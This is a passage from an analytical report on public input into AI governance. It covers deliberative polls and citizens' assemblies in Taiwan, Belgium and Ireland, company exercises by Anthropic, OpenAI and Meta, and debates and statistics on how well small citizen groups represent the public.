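| Platforms should have to disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |

An ordinary poll taken before the discussion would have found that five in six Taiwanese supported compulsory disclosure of algorithms, and a politician might have treated that as a mandate. After one afternoon of discussion, a third of this support was gone. Perhaps participants heard that disclosure could help people evade the rules, or that companies would resist giving away trade secrets. Support for fines and suspensions also fell, but stayed above 80%. A deliberative poll can therefore help officials judge whether a majority would survive discussion, which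 ordinary polls on AI do badly.

Some of the smaller changes may be chance. When the same *n* people answer twice, the margin of error on a net change *d* is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s-d^2}{n}}$$

where *s* is the share who switched in either direction. The ministry's figures cover 436 people. If 15% of them switched sides on labels, the margin is about 3.6 points, larger than the fall of 2.5. Even if half of them switched on disclosure, that margin would be only about 6 points, so the fall of 27.5 is certainly real. The true margins are somewhat wider, because people in the same room influence one another.

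Participants did not settle who should be in charge. After an afternoon's discussion, 85.3% agreed that platforms should have primary responsibility for accurate information, and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least 71% agreed with both. Since only one of them can have primary responsibility, the discussion doesn't seem to have removed the agreement bias that inflates ordinary polls.

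Participants learned less than they thought. Their average quiz score rose from 3.5 to 4.0 correct answers, but they rated their understanding of the challenges of AI development at 9.5 out of 10.

In Belgium, discussion made panel members much more favorable to AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 (an increase of 46%, though the official report gives 26%), and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, even though the same panel wrote that many professions were under threat. Swiss members also reported a more favorable view of AI at the end of their assembly.

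The Belgian figures are weak evidence that people fear AI less once they understand it. Petit and Oleart report that the organizers changed the experts for the last session because they thought participants had become too critical, so the panel's opinions may simply have followed the speakers. Trust in European institutions barely changed, which suggests that participants had not just become more positive about everything.

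Neither the Belgian nor the Taiwanese figures include a control group. An experiment by Sveinung Arnesen, James Fishkin and colleagues did, so it provides better evidence. It found that people became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about specific uses, according to the *Science and Technology* page of Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law. But accepting AI as an office tool is quite different from accepting a company's decision to release a frontier model. Learning about AI also doesn't always reassure people. In Taiwan, belief in AI's harms rose along with belief in its benefits, and for daily life it rose twice as much.

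### How few exercises dealt with frontier AI

The NTIA's consultation was the only one of these exercises to ask directly about a decision on frontier models, though the People's Panel on AI came close. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public influence over data and AI, brought together about a dozen people from across England in the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The panel questioned experts, attended public events on AI and followed news from the summit, where governments were discussing the risks of frontier models. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that the panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens. No such body exists. The summit's hosts had not commissioned the panel and had no obligation to respond to it.

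In other exercises, participants focused on more immediate concerns. In Switzerland, 63% of questionnaire respondents were very worried that AI could become too powerful or impossible to control. Assembly members asked in their preamble for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. Yet their proposals dealt with schools, jobs, copyright and cybercrime, and none set conditions for training or releasing a frontier model. Opinion polls show much the same pattern, with people worrying about extinction but giving priority to prices.

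The agendas also contributed. Belgium's organizers kept the workings of AI out of the discussion because they considered citizens' expertise "social and human, not technological". That makes sense for questions about work or schools, but people can't say much about when a company should stop training a model if nobody has explained how training works or what the safety tests measure.

An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, is pressing to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance. Companies have also backed their own exercises, including a poll of 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents (Stanford's Freeman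 Spogli Institute).

The most ambitious plan would apply this method to the pace of development itself. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes a global citizens' assembly that is independent of companies and governments. The essay compares the race between the United States and China to a stag hunt, a situation in which everyone does best by cooperating but will do so only if they trust the others. Say that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q* should then do the same if

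$$4q>2,\qquad\text{or}\quad q>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

On this account, the two countries lack assurance. Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe, and that evaluators hired by the companies can't be that witness.

The argument depends on the payoffs. If a country gained more by racing while its rival slowed down than by slowing down too, racing would always be better, and assurances about what the rival would do would not help. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. They may be right, but a citizens' assembly would first have to persuade governments of this, which is harder than anything the exercises held so far have attempted.

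### What the exercises cost and changed

An assembly costs far more per person than a call for comments. In Belgium, the fees for the 57 people who finished came to about €18,000, not counting hotels, child care, interpreters and the firms that ran the weekends. Participants also gave about 340 days of their time in total. Taiwan's poll involved more than seven times as many people for an afternoon each, which is cheaper per person but leaves less time to learn.

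In the table, a dash means that no cost figure is available.

| Exercise | People and time | Known cost or funding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consultation on open weights, 2024 | 326 replies | — | The final report did not explain how comments affected it |
| Colombia's consultation on its AI roadmap, 2024 | 73 replies | — | The ministry reported improvements but marked none |
| Australia's consultation on responsible AI, 2023 | 510 replies, plus meetings | — | A published response and a temporary expert group |
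| People's Panel on AI, England, 2023 | About a dozen people, one week | — | No global governing body followed |
| Belgium's citizen panel, 2024 | 60 people, three weekends | About €18,000 in fees alone | Offered as inspiration for the EU's agenda, with no clear effect |
| Taiwan's deliberative poll, 2024 | 447 people, one afternoon | — | Talks with companies, and a bill that matched some of the results |
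| French-speaking Switzerland's assembly, 2025 | 40 people, four days | Paid for by the EPFL AI Center and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz | Offered as a basis for later debate |
| Snohomish County's assembly, reported in November 2026 | 40 people, three weekends | — | 35 recommendations for the county to consider |

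## What have AI companies done with public input?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked a thousand or more people how AI should behave, and each has made some minor changes that it credits to the answers. The companies chose the questions, almost all of which were about how a chatbot should treat its users, and did not have to follow the results.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its models partly through Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, its "constitution". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than the scattered judgments of paid raters. Developers can also easily replace one list with another. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, trained a model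 on a list that came from members of the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the process.

The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had produced many useless statements. The filter probably improved the results, but it excluded the people who pay the least attention to AI.

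Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on other people's statements. They chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. They never talked to one another. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that a constitution couldn't put into practice, which left 275 statements.

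### Finding statements that both groups support

Polis uses the votes to look for groups of people who think alike. It places everyone on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted similarly close together, and then divides the map into clusters. In this case it found two, with 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than the 1,002 participants, a discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain.)

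The researchers scored each statement *s* by multiplying the share of group A that agreed with it by the share of group B that did:

$$\text{score}(s)=P_A(s)\times P_B(s)$$

Suppose that 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one want a chatbot to avoid jokes, while 86% of each group want it to admit mistakes. Avoiding jokes has more support overall, 88% against 86%, but it scores only 0.98 × 0.70, or about 0.69, while admitting mistakes scores 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74. The formula can therefore rank a statement with strong support in both groups above one with more support overall but less in the smaller group.

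In the experiment, a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution, so only the rule about mistakes would have qualified. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they had the same number, so the cutoff had no theoretical basis.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula weakens this objection, because the smaller group could block a statement with only about 35% of the people. But a minority scattered across both groups could not block one. If one person in ten in each group strongly opposed a statement and everyone else agreed with it, the statement would score 0.81 and pass easily.

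Huang and colleagues found little polarization, but they are too hopeful in suggesting that public participation might transcend partisan divides. Few people will disagree that a chatbot should be respectful, and asking people whether they agree invites agreement bias. The process also never made anyone choose between principles. The final list favors both the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible" and the one that is "the least dangerous or hateful", with no rule for which the model should follow when the two conflict.

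### From statements to a trained model

The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The rewording also changed the meaning of some statements. Some participants had written that AI should never control or rule humans, which became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". Those participants may have wanted limits on what companies build, but the process could only produce guidance on what a chatbot says.

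Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. In Constitutional AI, a model first uses the constitution's principles to criticize and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, then trains on the rewritten answers. Next, it produces pairs of answers. A model picks the answer in each pair that better fits one of the principles, and further training rewards answers like the ones picked.

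| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias in nine categories (BBQ) | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

The two models were about equally capable. The ratings by people use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, so raters found Anthropic's version very slightly more harmless. (The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", but its text treats a higher number as better.)

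The drop in bias is the most encouraging result, and it was especially large for disability. That fits the difference between the lists, since only the public's included a principle that responses should be accessible to people with disabilities. However, the researchers trained only one model on each list. The experiment is good evidence that changing a constitution changes a model, but a list written by a few disability experts might have reduced bias just as much.

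On political questions, the model with the public's constitution resembled the American public less than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers think this is because it declined to give opinions more often, after the public had asked for impartiality. People may not want a chatbot that shares their views, so a model can follow the public's wishes without sounding like the public. But *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had measured how closely such a model follows each of its principles.

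Anthropic used a little of this. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from the experiment. The company wrote the much longer constitution of January 2026 itself, without a public vote.

### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

OpenAI began by funding research on methods, giving ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It chose the teams from nearly 1,000 applications across 113 countries. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what they learned. One team produced guidelines for chatbots, including on vaccines, that were supported by more than 72% of Democrats, of independents and of Republicans. Several teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic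 about AI.

The company then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. Its largest published exercise compared people's preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A separate model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

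People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If agreement means preferring the same one of two answers, guessing would have produced 50%. The 80% may also overstate support for the Model Spec. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which might partly explain why its rankings matched people's choices.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Despite substantial support, OpenAI declined to allow political content tailored to particular people, because this could enable targeted persuasion on a large scale. It also postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults.

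Where participants clearly disagreed with OpenAI, they sometimes wanted looser rules, although most Americans tell pollsters they want AI companies to be more careful. The method helps explain this, because participants judged one conversation at a time. Somebody looking at a single political message has little reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent ten million. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation. It also didn't ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

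The program has continued mainly as research. In January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria for good answers, many of them written by the same participants. The researchers tested whether the criteria could predict the preferences of 982 people, 297 of them new to the study. Answers that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60% of comparisons, which is better than chance but far from a reliable substitute for asking people. According to a note accompanying the dataset, the criteria represent the participants' views and not OpenAI's. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

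### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has run the largest public input exercises. Its Community Forums are mostly deliberative polls, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps design and run. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part in a 2022 forum on bullying in the "metaverse", Meta's virtual-reality worlds. Meta says this forum directly influenced its decision to offer "mute assist", which uses automatic speech detection in public virtual worlds.

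Meta's first forum on generative AI took place over a weekend in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports that participants considered 38 proposals about chatbots, while a control group of 1,108 only answered the surveys. After the discussions, the share who thought AI had a positive impact was higher in every country, by 4 to 9 percentage points.

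The participants almost certainly had more experience with AI than the public did, although Chang and colleagues call them highly representative. About 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event. In a Pew survey the following February, only 23% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT. YouGov recruited the participants and weighted the American results by age, gender, race and education, but the weighting would not have corrected a gap that large. Non-users were generally more cautious about the proposals, so the results probably overstate the public's enthusiasm for chatbots at the time.

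Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the forum influenced notices about AI activity, the way chatbots remember earlier conversations, and a more neutral default style. Meta reports that participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use past conversations as long as people know about it. This result suited the company, since a chatbot that remembers its users is more useful to them and harder to leave, so it is unclear how much the forum changed Meta's plans.

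A 2024 forum brought together 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that they favored AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) that remember conversations and respond to emotional cues. After outside criticism, Meta promised to publish more about what it did with the results, and the lab planned calls to update past participants.

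In November 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum of 503 people in India and the United States. Participants were comfortable with AI agents doing repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones unless the user had to approve the final step. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announced a second industry forum for 2026, with more companies.

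### Who chose the questions and who had to act

The table lists the main exercises. A dash means that the sponsor's summary names no resulting change.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Change credited to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Over 6,300 in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality | A muting tool |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 in the United States | A chatbot's principles | A principle on disability rights |
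| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | How chatbots treat users | Notices, memory and a neutral default |
| Meta, 2024 | 887 in five countries | How agents treat users | — |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Answers to sensitive prompts | A clearer rule on political content |
| Meta, 2025 | 550 in India and the United States | Privacy and smart glasses or other wearables | — |
| Six companies, 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | Limits on AI agents | — |

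The sponsors set the agenda every time. Meta picked the topics and, in 2023, the countries. OpenAI selected the prompts. Anthropic's experiment gave participants the most freedom, because they could write their own statements, but it asked them only for rules for a chatbot. Outside experts checked some of the briefing materials. For the industry forum, the reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a group that campaigns for digital rights. Such review guards against slanted information but doesn't let anyone add a question that the companies would rather avoid.

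None of the companies had to act on the results, and Meta's history suggests why a company might avoid such a promise. From 2009, Meta, then called Facebook, let users vote on changes to its policies and promised to follow the results if at least 30% of them took part. In 2012 it proposed ending these votes, and 88% of the roughly 669,000 people who voted opposed the change. But Facebook had around a billion users, so the result would have been binding only if about 300 million had voted. Turnout was below 0.1%, and the company went ahead. A promise with such a high threshold is unlikely to constrain a company when few people are paying attention.

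Companies can have good reasons to keep the final decision. OpenAI was probably wise to refuse to allow targeted political messages, and because it published its reasons, its decision is easier to trace than the US government's response to comments on open weights. However, OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in its hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

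Nearly every exercise concerned how models should behave, rather than their training, their release or the pace of development. The closest to an exception was a pilot that OpenAI ran with the Collective Intelligence Project in June 2023, which asked the US public to rank the risks of AI. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* says the ranking would inform tests of models and the criteria for releasing them. OpenAI has not identified a release that the ranking delayed or changed. Meta's forum on wearables also went beyond behavior by asking who should decide the rules for that technology.

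### What companies can do that governments can't

A company can act on public input quickly, for example by changing a chatbot's default settings within months. Belgium's citizens, by contrast, first met after negotiators had settled the EU's AI Act. A company can also measure the input's effect. Anthropic's two models differed only in their constitutions, so researchers could compare them directly. They cannot make such a comparison when a ministry says that it has "taken comments into account".

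Companies can also consult people in other countries. Meta's 2024 forum asked for the views of Nigerians and Turks, who have no vote on American AI policy and whose governments have limited influence over American firms. Broxmeyer (2024), writing for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, argues that publishing the results can help others. OpenAI and the researchers behind the public constitution also released their data.

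These advantages matter for questions such as how a chatbot should discuss religion. People who will never read a government notice can give a useful answer after a short introduction, and the company can try that answer and drop it if it works badly. The advantages matter less for a decision to release a dangerous model, because that decision may be impossible to reverse.

### Participation without power

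In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked eight forms of participation, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation on the fourth rung and called it tokenism when people have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. By that standard, all the exercises in the table are tokenism, however well the organizers ran them.

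Some people close to the work accept part of this criticism. Aviv Ovadya, who advised OpenAI's grant program and saw Meta's process from the inside, was excited by the forums as a proof of concept. But in an article excerpted by The Living Library, he wrote that participants would need "greater power and agency" for the process to be truly democratic. Huang and colleagues warn that their method leaves out companies' governance decisions and could distract people from them. Their experiment's instructions told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", though the main product was a research model.

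Public input also seems to have had little effect where it should have mattered. Meta says participants in 2023 stressed the needs of vulnerable users and that this informed its product strategy. In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta rules document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages.

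A public input exercise may still improve a company's image without giving anyone control. Two of OpenAI's grant teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. That would be false reassurance if the company then ignored their input. The effect on the wider public is probably small, since few people hear about these exercises, but a legislator who hears about them may conclude that a law is less necessary.

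None of this proves that the companies mainly wanted publicity. A Meta official told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", and a company can want both good press and honest advice. A more useful test is whether a company has consulted the public when following an unwelcome answer would have been expensive. Meta could have done so in October 2023, but the forum's twelve main questions, which covered subjects such as offensive topics and romantic relationships with chatbots, did not include whether Meta should publish its models' weights. Nine months later, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, which it could not then withdraw.

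## Can a small informed group speak for an inattentive public?

A small group of citizens who have studied an issue can give a rough idea of what everybody else would think after studying it too. Political theorists disagree about whether everybody else should accept the group's verdict. Some think a fair lottery makes its members representatives of the public, while others think obeying them would mean giving up self-government. Evidence on sampling and public reactions favors a modest role, in which the group puts questions to politicians or voters, who make the final decision.

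### What people would think if they had the time

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to show what people would think about an issue under good conditions for thinking about it. In his view, ordinary polls mostly collect impressions of headlines. A government that relies on them must either follow people who haven't considered the subject or ignore the public.

Fishkin describes a deliberative poll from 2011, when Japan's government was considering a switch to individual pension funds. Support for the switch fell from 69% of participants to 29% after they realized that each worker would bear the risk of bad investments. Support grew for a higher consumption tax to pay for the existing system, and the government eventually took a similar course. Fishkin asks which of the two majorities the government should have followed. The same question applies to AI policy,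 since many people have hardly thought about AI before they are polled on it.

Hélène Landemore goes further in *Open Democracy* (2020), arguing that people chosen by lottery can represent the public without anyone having voted for them, as the Council of 500 did in ancient Athens. Elections favor people who are rich, educated or well connected, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance of power. She would move much of the work of lawmaking to assemblies of 150 to about 1,000 people. But in a 2022 symposium that Mansbridge introduced, Landemore added that the system would also need referendums, because only a referendum comes close to assembling the whole people.

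Members of citizens' assemblies don't always see themselves as representatives. Of the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, about a third said they spoke only for themselves, and 22 said they spoke for the public. The legal scholar Ethan Leib suggested that members should take an oath, as jurors do. An oath might make them feel more responsible to the public, but voters still couldn't remove them.

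### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* that giving such groups the power to decide would require "blind deference" from everyone else. Lafont (2020) explains in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* that people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information. Choosing a politician by tossing a coin is blind in this sense, but voting for one who shares your values isn't, even if you know nothing about the laws she will write.

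Lafont thinks deferring to a mini-public is like tossing a coin. If the group mirrors the population, some members share your values and others don't, and you can't tell in advance which side will win. Freely agreeing to defer doesn't make the arrangement democratic, she argues, since people who authorize a dictator don't live in a democracy, even if they can withdraw the authorization later.

The comparison with a coin toss is too strong. Suppose a representative group studies an issue and divides 70 to 30. Someone with no idea which side they would have joined has a 70% chance that it would have been the majority, which is some reason to follow it. Lafont herself accepts that deferring to a majority isn't blind if you do it because majority rule gives you the best chance of getting your way.

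But her objection is powerful when people know that their values are unusual. A person who believes that life begins at conception learns very little from a mini-public's approval of gene editing in embryos. The mini-public might have believed that the technique is harmless, or that its benefits outweigh harm to some individuals, and this person may reject both beliefs. A similar problem arises in deciding how much risk of mass death to accept for medical progress.

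Lafont also worries that if uninterested people copy the group's verdict in a referendum, the result could give a false impression of overwhelming agreement. A proposal that 65% would have supported on their own judgment might get 80%, and its opponents would then find it harder to reopen the question.

Fishkin replies that deference needn't be blind if the group's reasons are clear, as they were in Japan. He also proposes a national "Deliberation Day", on which the government would pay all voters to discuss an issue in small groups. If nearly everyone took part, few people would have to defer to those who did. This answers Lafont in principle, but at $100 a person it would cost about $27 billion in the United States each time, so it could be used for very few decisions about AI.

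### Using the group to start an argument

Lafont would keep mini-publics but have them inform the public instead of deciding for it. A minority could use a favorable verdict as "a powerful tool to challenge consolidated majorities", as she is quoted in Equality by Lot's *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024). Before a referendum, a mini-public could give voters the main arguments. It could also explain a new issue before most people had formed an opinion. This last use suits frontier AI best, because most Americans already want stricter rules but few have considered which ones.

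Fishkin objects that Lafont's approach isn't very participatory either, because it relies partly on citizens' right to challenge laws in court, and few people ever bring a lawsuit. Lafont answers that an institution can help the public deliberate without involving everyone directly, as newspapers do. That is a fair reply if the public pays attention to such institutions.

An experiment in Ireland gives her some support. Before the 2018 referendum on removing blasphemy from the constitution, Suiter, Muradova and colleagues (2021) tested whether a statement from a mini-public could inform people who hadn't taken part. According to The Living Library's *Scaling up Deliberation*, people who saw information about the group and its findings knew more about the policy, and reading its arguments for and against increased their empathy for the other side. However, the researchers showed people the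 material directly, and a government would have to find another way to get inattentive people to read it.

### How well 60 people can mirror a country

Fishkin's and Landemore's arguments both require the group to resemble the public. Suppose that organizers choose 60 adults entirely at random, and that all of them come. If a share *p* of the public holds some view, the 95% margin of error for a group of *n* people is

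$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* at 0.5, the margin is about 13 points for 60 people and 3 points for 1,000. If 55% of the public leaned towards a pause in AI development, the chance of starting with a majority that leaned the other way would be about 18% for a random group of 60 and below 0.1% for a random group of 1,000.

A small group can also miss a minority completely. If 5% of the population belongs to it, the chance that none of the 60 members do is

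$$0.95^{60}\approx 0.046$$

or about 5%. Many mini-publics are smaller still. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, found a median of 40 participants in a database from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. At that size the chance is 13%.

Organizers can prevent this with stratified selection, which sets the number of places for each part of the population in advance. A 5% minority would get three of the 60 places. But organizers can match only a few traits at once. Spada and Peixoto imagine matching a group on gender and on four other traits with five categories each. Including just one person from every combination would take 1,250 people (5⁴ × 2).

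Stratified selection also reduces the margin of error on opinions only slightly. If the traits used for selection explain 10% of the differences in people's views on AI, the margin for a group of 60 falls from about 13 points to 12.

Discussion adds another kind of error, because everyone in the room hears the same speakers and the members influence one another. A second group might reach a different conclusion. If the particular assembly accounts for a share *ρ* of the variation in final opinions, the margin grows by a factor of

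$$\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Even with *ρ* at 0.05, the margin for 60 people doubles to about 25 points. A single assembly of 600 would still have a margin of 22 points, but ten separate assemblies of 60 would reduce the margin to 8. Spada and Peixoto favor combining separate groups for this reason, though they warn that this is difficult when each group writes its own proposals.

Some practitioners instead require a large majority. In *How representative is it really?*, Spada and Peixoto discuss this with a practitioner whose groups adopt only proposals with at least 80% support. The rule protects well against random error, since the simple sampling margin around 80% is about ten points for 60 people. The rule doesn't help if a proposal's supporters were more likely to attend. It also favors whatever happens when the group can't agree, which for frontier AI usually means companies continue to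 decide.

### The people who decline

Most people who receive an invitation turn it down. Spada and Peixoto report a median acceptance rate of 4% among the 343 cases with usable data. The rates aren't fully comparable because organizers count acceptance differently. Britain's 2017 assembly on Brexit, for example, could have reported 55%, the share of people who expressed interest, or 23%, the share who agreed to enter the final draw.

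Refusal does more damage on an issue of low salience. Imagine that 10% of people care a lot about AI and that 20% of them accept an invitation, compared with 2% of everyone else. The overall acceptance rate is then 3.8%, close to the median, but the share of volunteers who care a lot about AI is

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.20}{0.10\times 0.20+0.90\times 0.02}\approx 0.53$$

A group meant to speak for an inattentive public would consist mostly of people who already follow AI. This distortion would probably be smaller for a mini-public on the cost of living, because most people already care about prices.

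Organizers could ask people how much they care about AI and reserve nine in ten places for those who care little. This would help, but the 2% of uninterested people who accept may still differ from the 98% who decline, for example by having more free time or more trust in government. The political scientist Vincent Jacquet found that some people decline because they doubt their abilities or dislike public meetings, and others because they expect the group to have no effect. Payment and child care can't solve all of these problems. Compulsory service might solve more of them, but American juries still overrepresent white, older and more educated people.

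Christopher Achen, another political scientist in the symposium, calls the people who volunteer for assemblies "a really bad sample". He notes that well-educated people had more than twice their proportionate share of places in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands. Landemore replies that elected parliaments are far less representative. She is right about who sits in them, but voters chose them and can replace them.

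### Whether everyone else accepts the result

People on the losing side of a political decision seem to accept it a little more readily if a mini-public recommended it. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. Each then read about an imaginary decision that went against their preference, made either by parliament or by referendum. Depending on the version, a mini-public had recommended the same decision, recommended the opposite or played no part.

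The table shows how much each feature raised people's ratings, on scales from 0 to 10. An asterisk marks an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

| Feature of the decision | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A mini-public took part and the decision followed its advice | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| A mini-public took part and the decision went against its advice | +0.45 | +0.14* |
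| Voters decided by referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

The mini-public had a benefit even though everyone in the experiment got an unwelcome outcome, but rejecting the group's advice removed most of that benefit. The referendum had a larger effect than the mini-public even when the decision followed the group's advice, perhaps because a referendum gives everybody a vote. The benefit of mini-publics was mostly among people with little trust in politicians.

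*Process vs. Outcome?* (Werner and Marien, 2022) also found that participation made decisions seem fairer than those made by representatives alone. It drew on twelve experiments in the Netherlands and Sweden with 5,352 people in total.

Political support may be lower when a government ignores a mini-public than when it never convenes one. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, asked 3,102 Belgians to read about an imaginary mini-public that advised the government on transport. Compared with an ordinary government decision, political support tended to be higher if the government adopted all the recommendations and lower if it adopted none. Germann and colleagues found no such harm in Ireland, so the risk may depend on the country, the issue or what the researchers measured.

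Other sources of advice can raise perceived legitimacy at least as much as citizens' assemblies do. In *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?*, Graham (2026) compared assemblies with five other sources, using responses from 2,376 people across 42 policy issues. Assemblies raised perceived legitimacy but ranked in the middle, behind experts and written consultations. Among people who disliked the outcome, advice increased perceived legitimacy but did not make them more willing to accept the decision. This result on acceptance is less encouraging than the Irish one and covers a much wider range of issues.

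A mini-public also loses some of its appeal when its sample is unrepresentative. In a later Irish experiment, Germann told some people that the group included five percentage points too many graduates, or too many people who had initially disagreed with them on the issue. Either bias cut the gain in perceived fairness roughly in half, and 20 points too many opponents eliminated it. This would give organizers of an assembly on AI a practical reason, as well as a statistical one, to recruit uninterested people.

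In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that people knew about the advice, which is a limitation that matters especially for AI. About two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of their country's 2016–2018 assembly, but few people hear about exercises on AI. If one person in twenty knew about a mini-public, and its advice raised their acceptance by 0.58 points, the average gain across the public would be only 0.03 points.

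### Ireland's assemblies and France's convention

Ireland has the best-known record of linking mini-publics to a decision by the whole electorate. Voters must approve any change to its constitution in a referendum, but the government and parliament decide which of a mini-public's recommendations go to a vote. Germann and colleagues note, for example, that by 2022 politicians had not acted on a proposal for a fixed-term parliament. The Constitutional Convention of 2012–2014, which had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, recommended allowing same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. The Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018, which had 99 citizens and a chair, recommended removing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018.

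This arrangement largely avoids Lafont's objection, because voters decided the questions the groups raised. Voters also didn't always follow the groups' recommendations. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73% rejected another of the Convention's proposals, to lower the minimum age for presidents from 35 to 21. In March 2024, 68% and 74% voted against two amendments on family and care that followed an assembly on gender equality. But the government had changed the assembly's wording, so voters were only partly judging the assembly's advice.

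Achen thinks the successes prove little, because polls already showed majorities for change and politicians used the groups to avoid blame for defying the Catholic Church. Landemore replies that if politicians couldn't act without the groups, the groups made a difference. Both points can be true, but Ireland had argued about abortion for decades. The case therefore shows how a mini-public can help when voters already know the issue, and is much weaker evidence about a subject that few of them follow.

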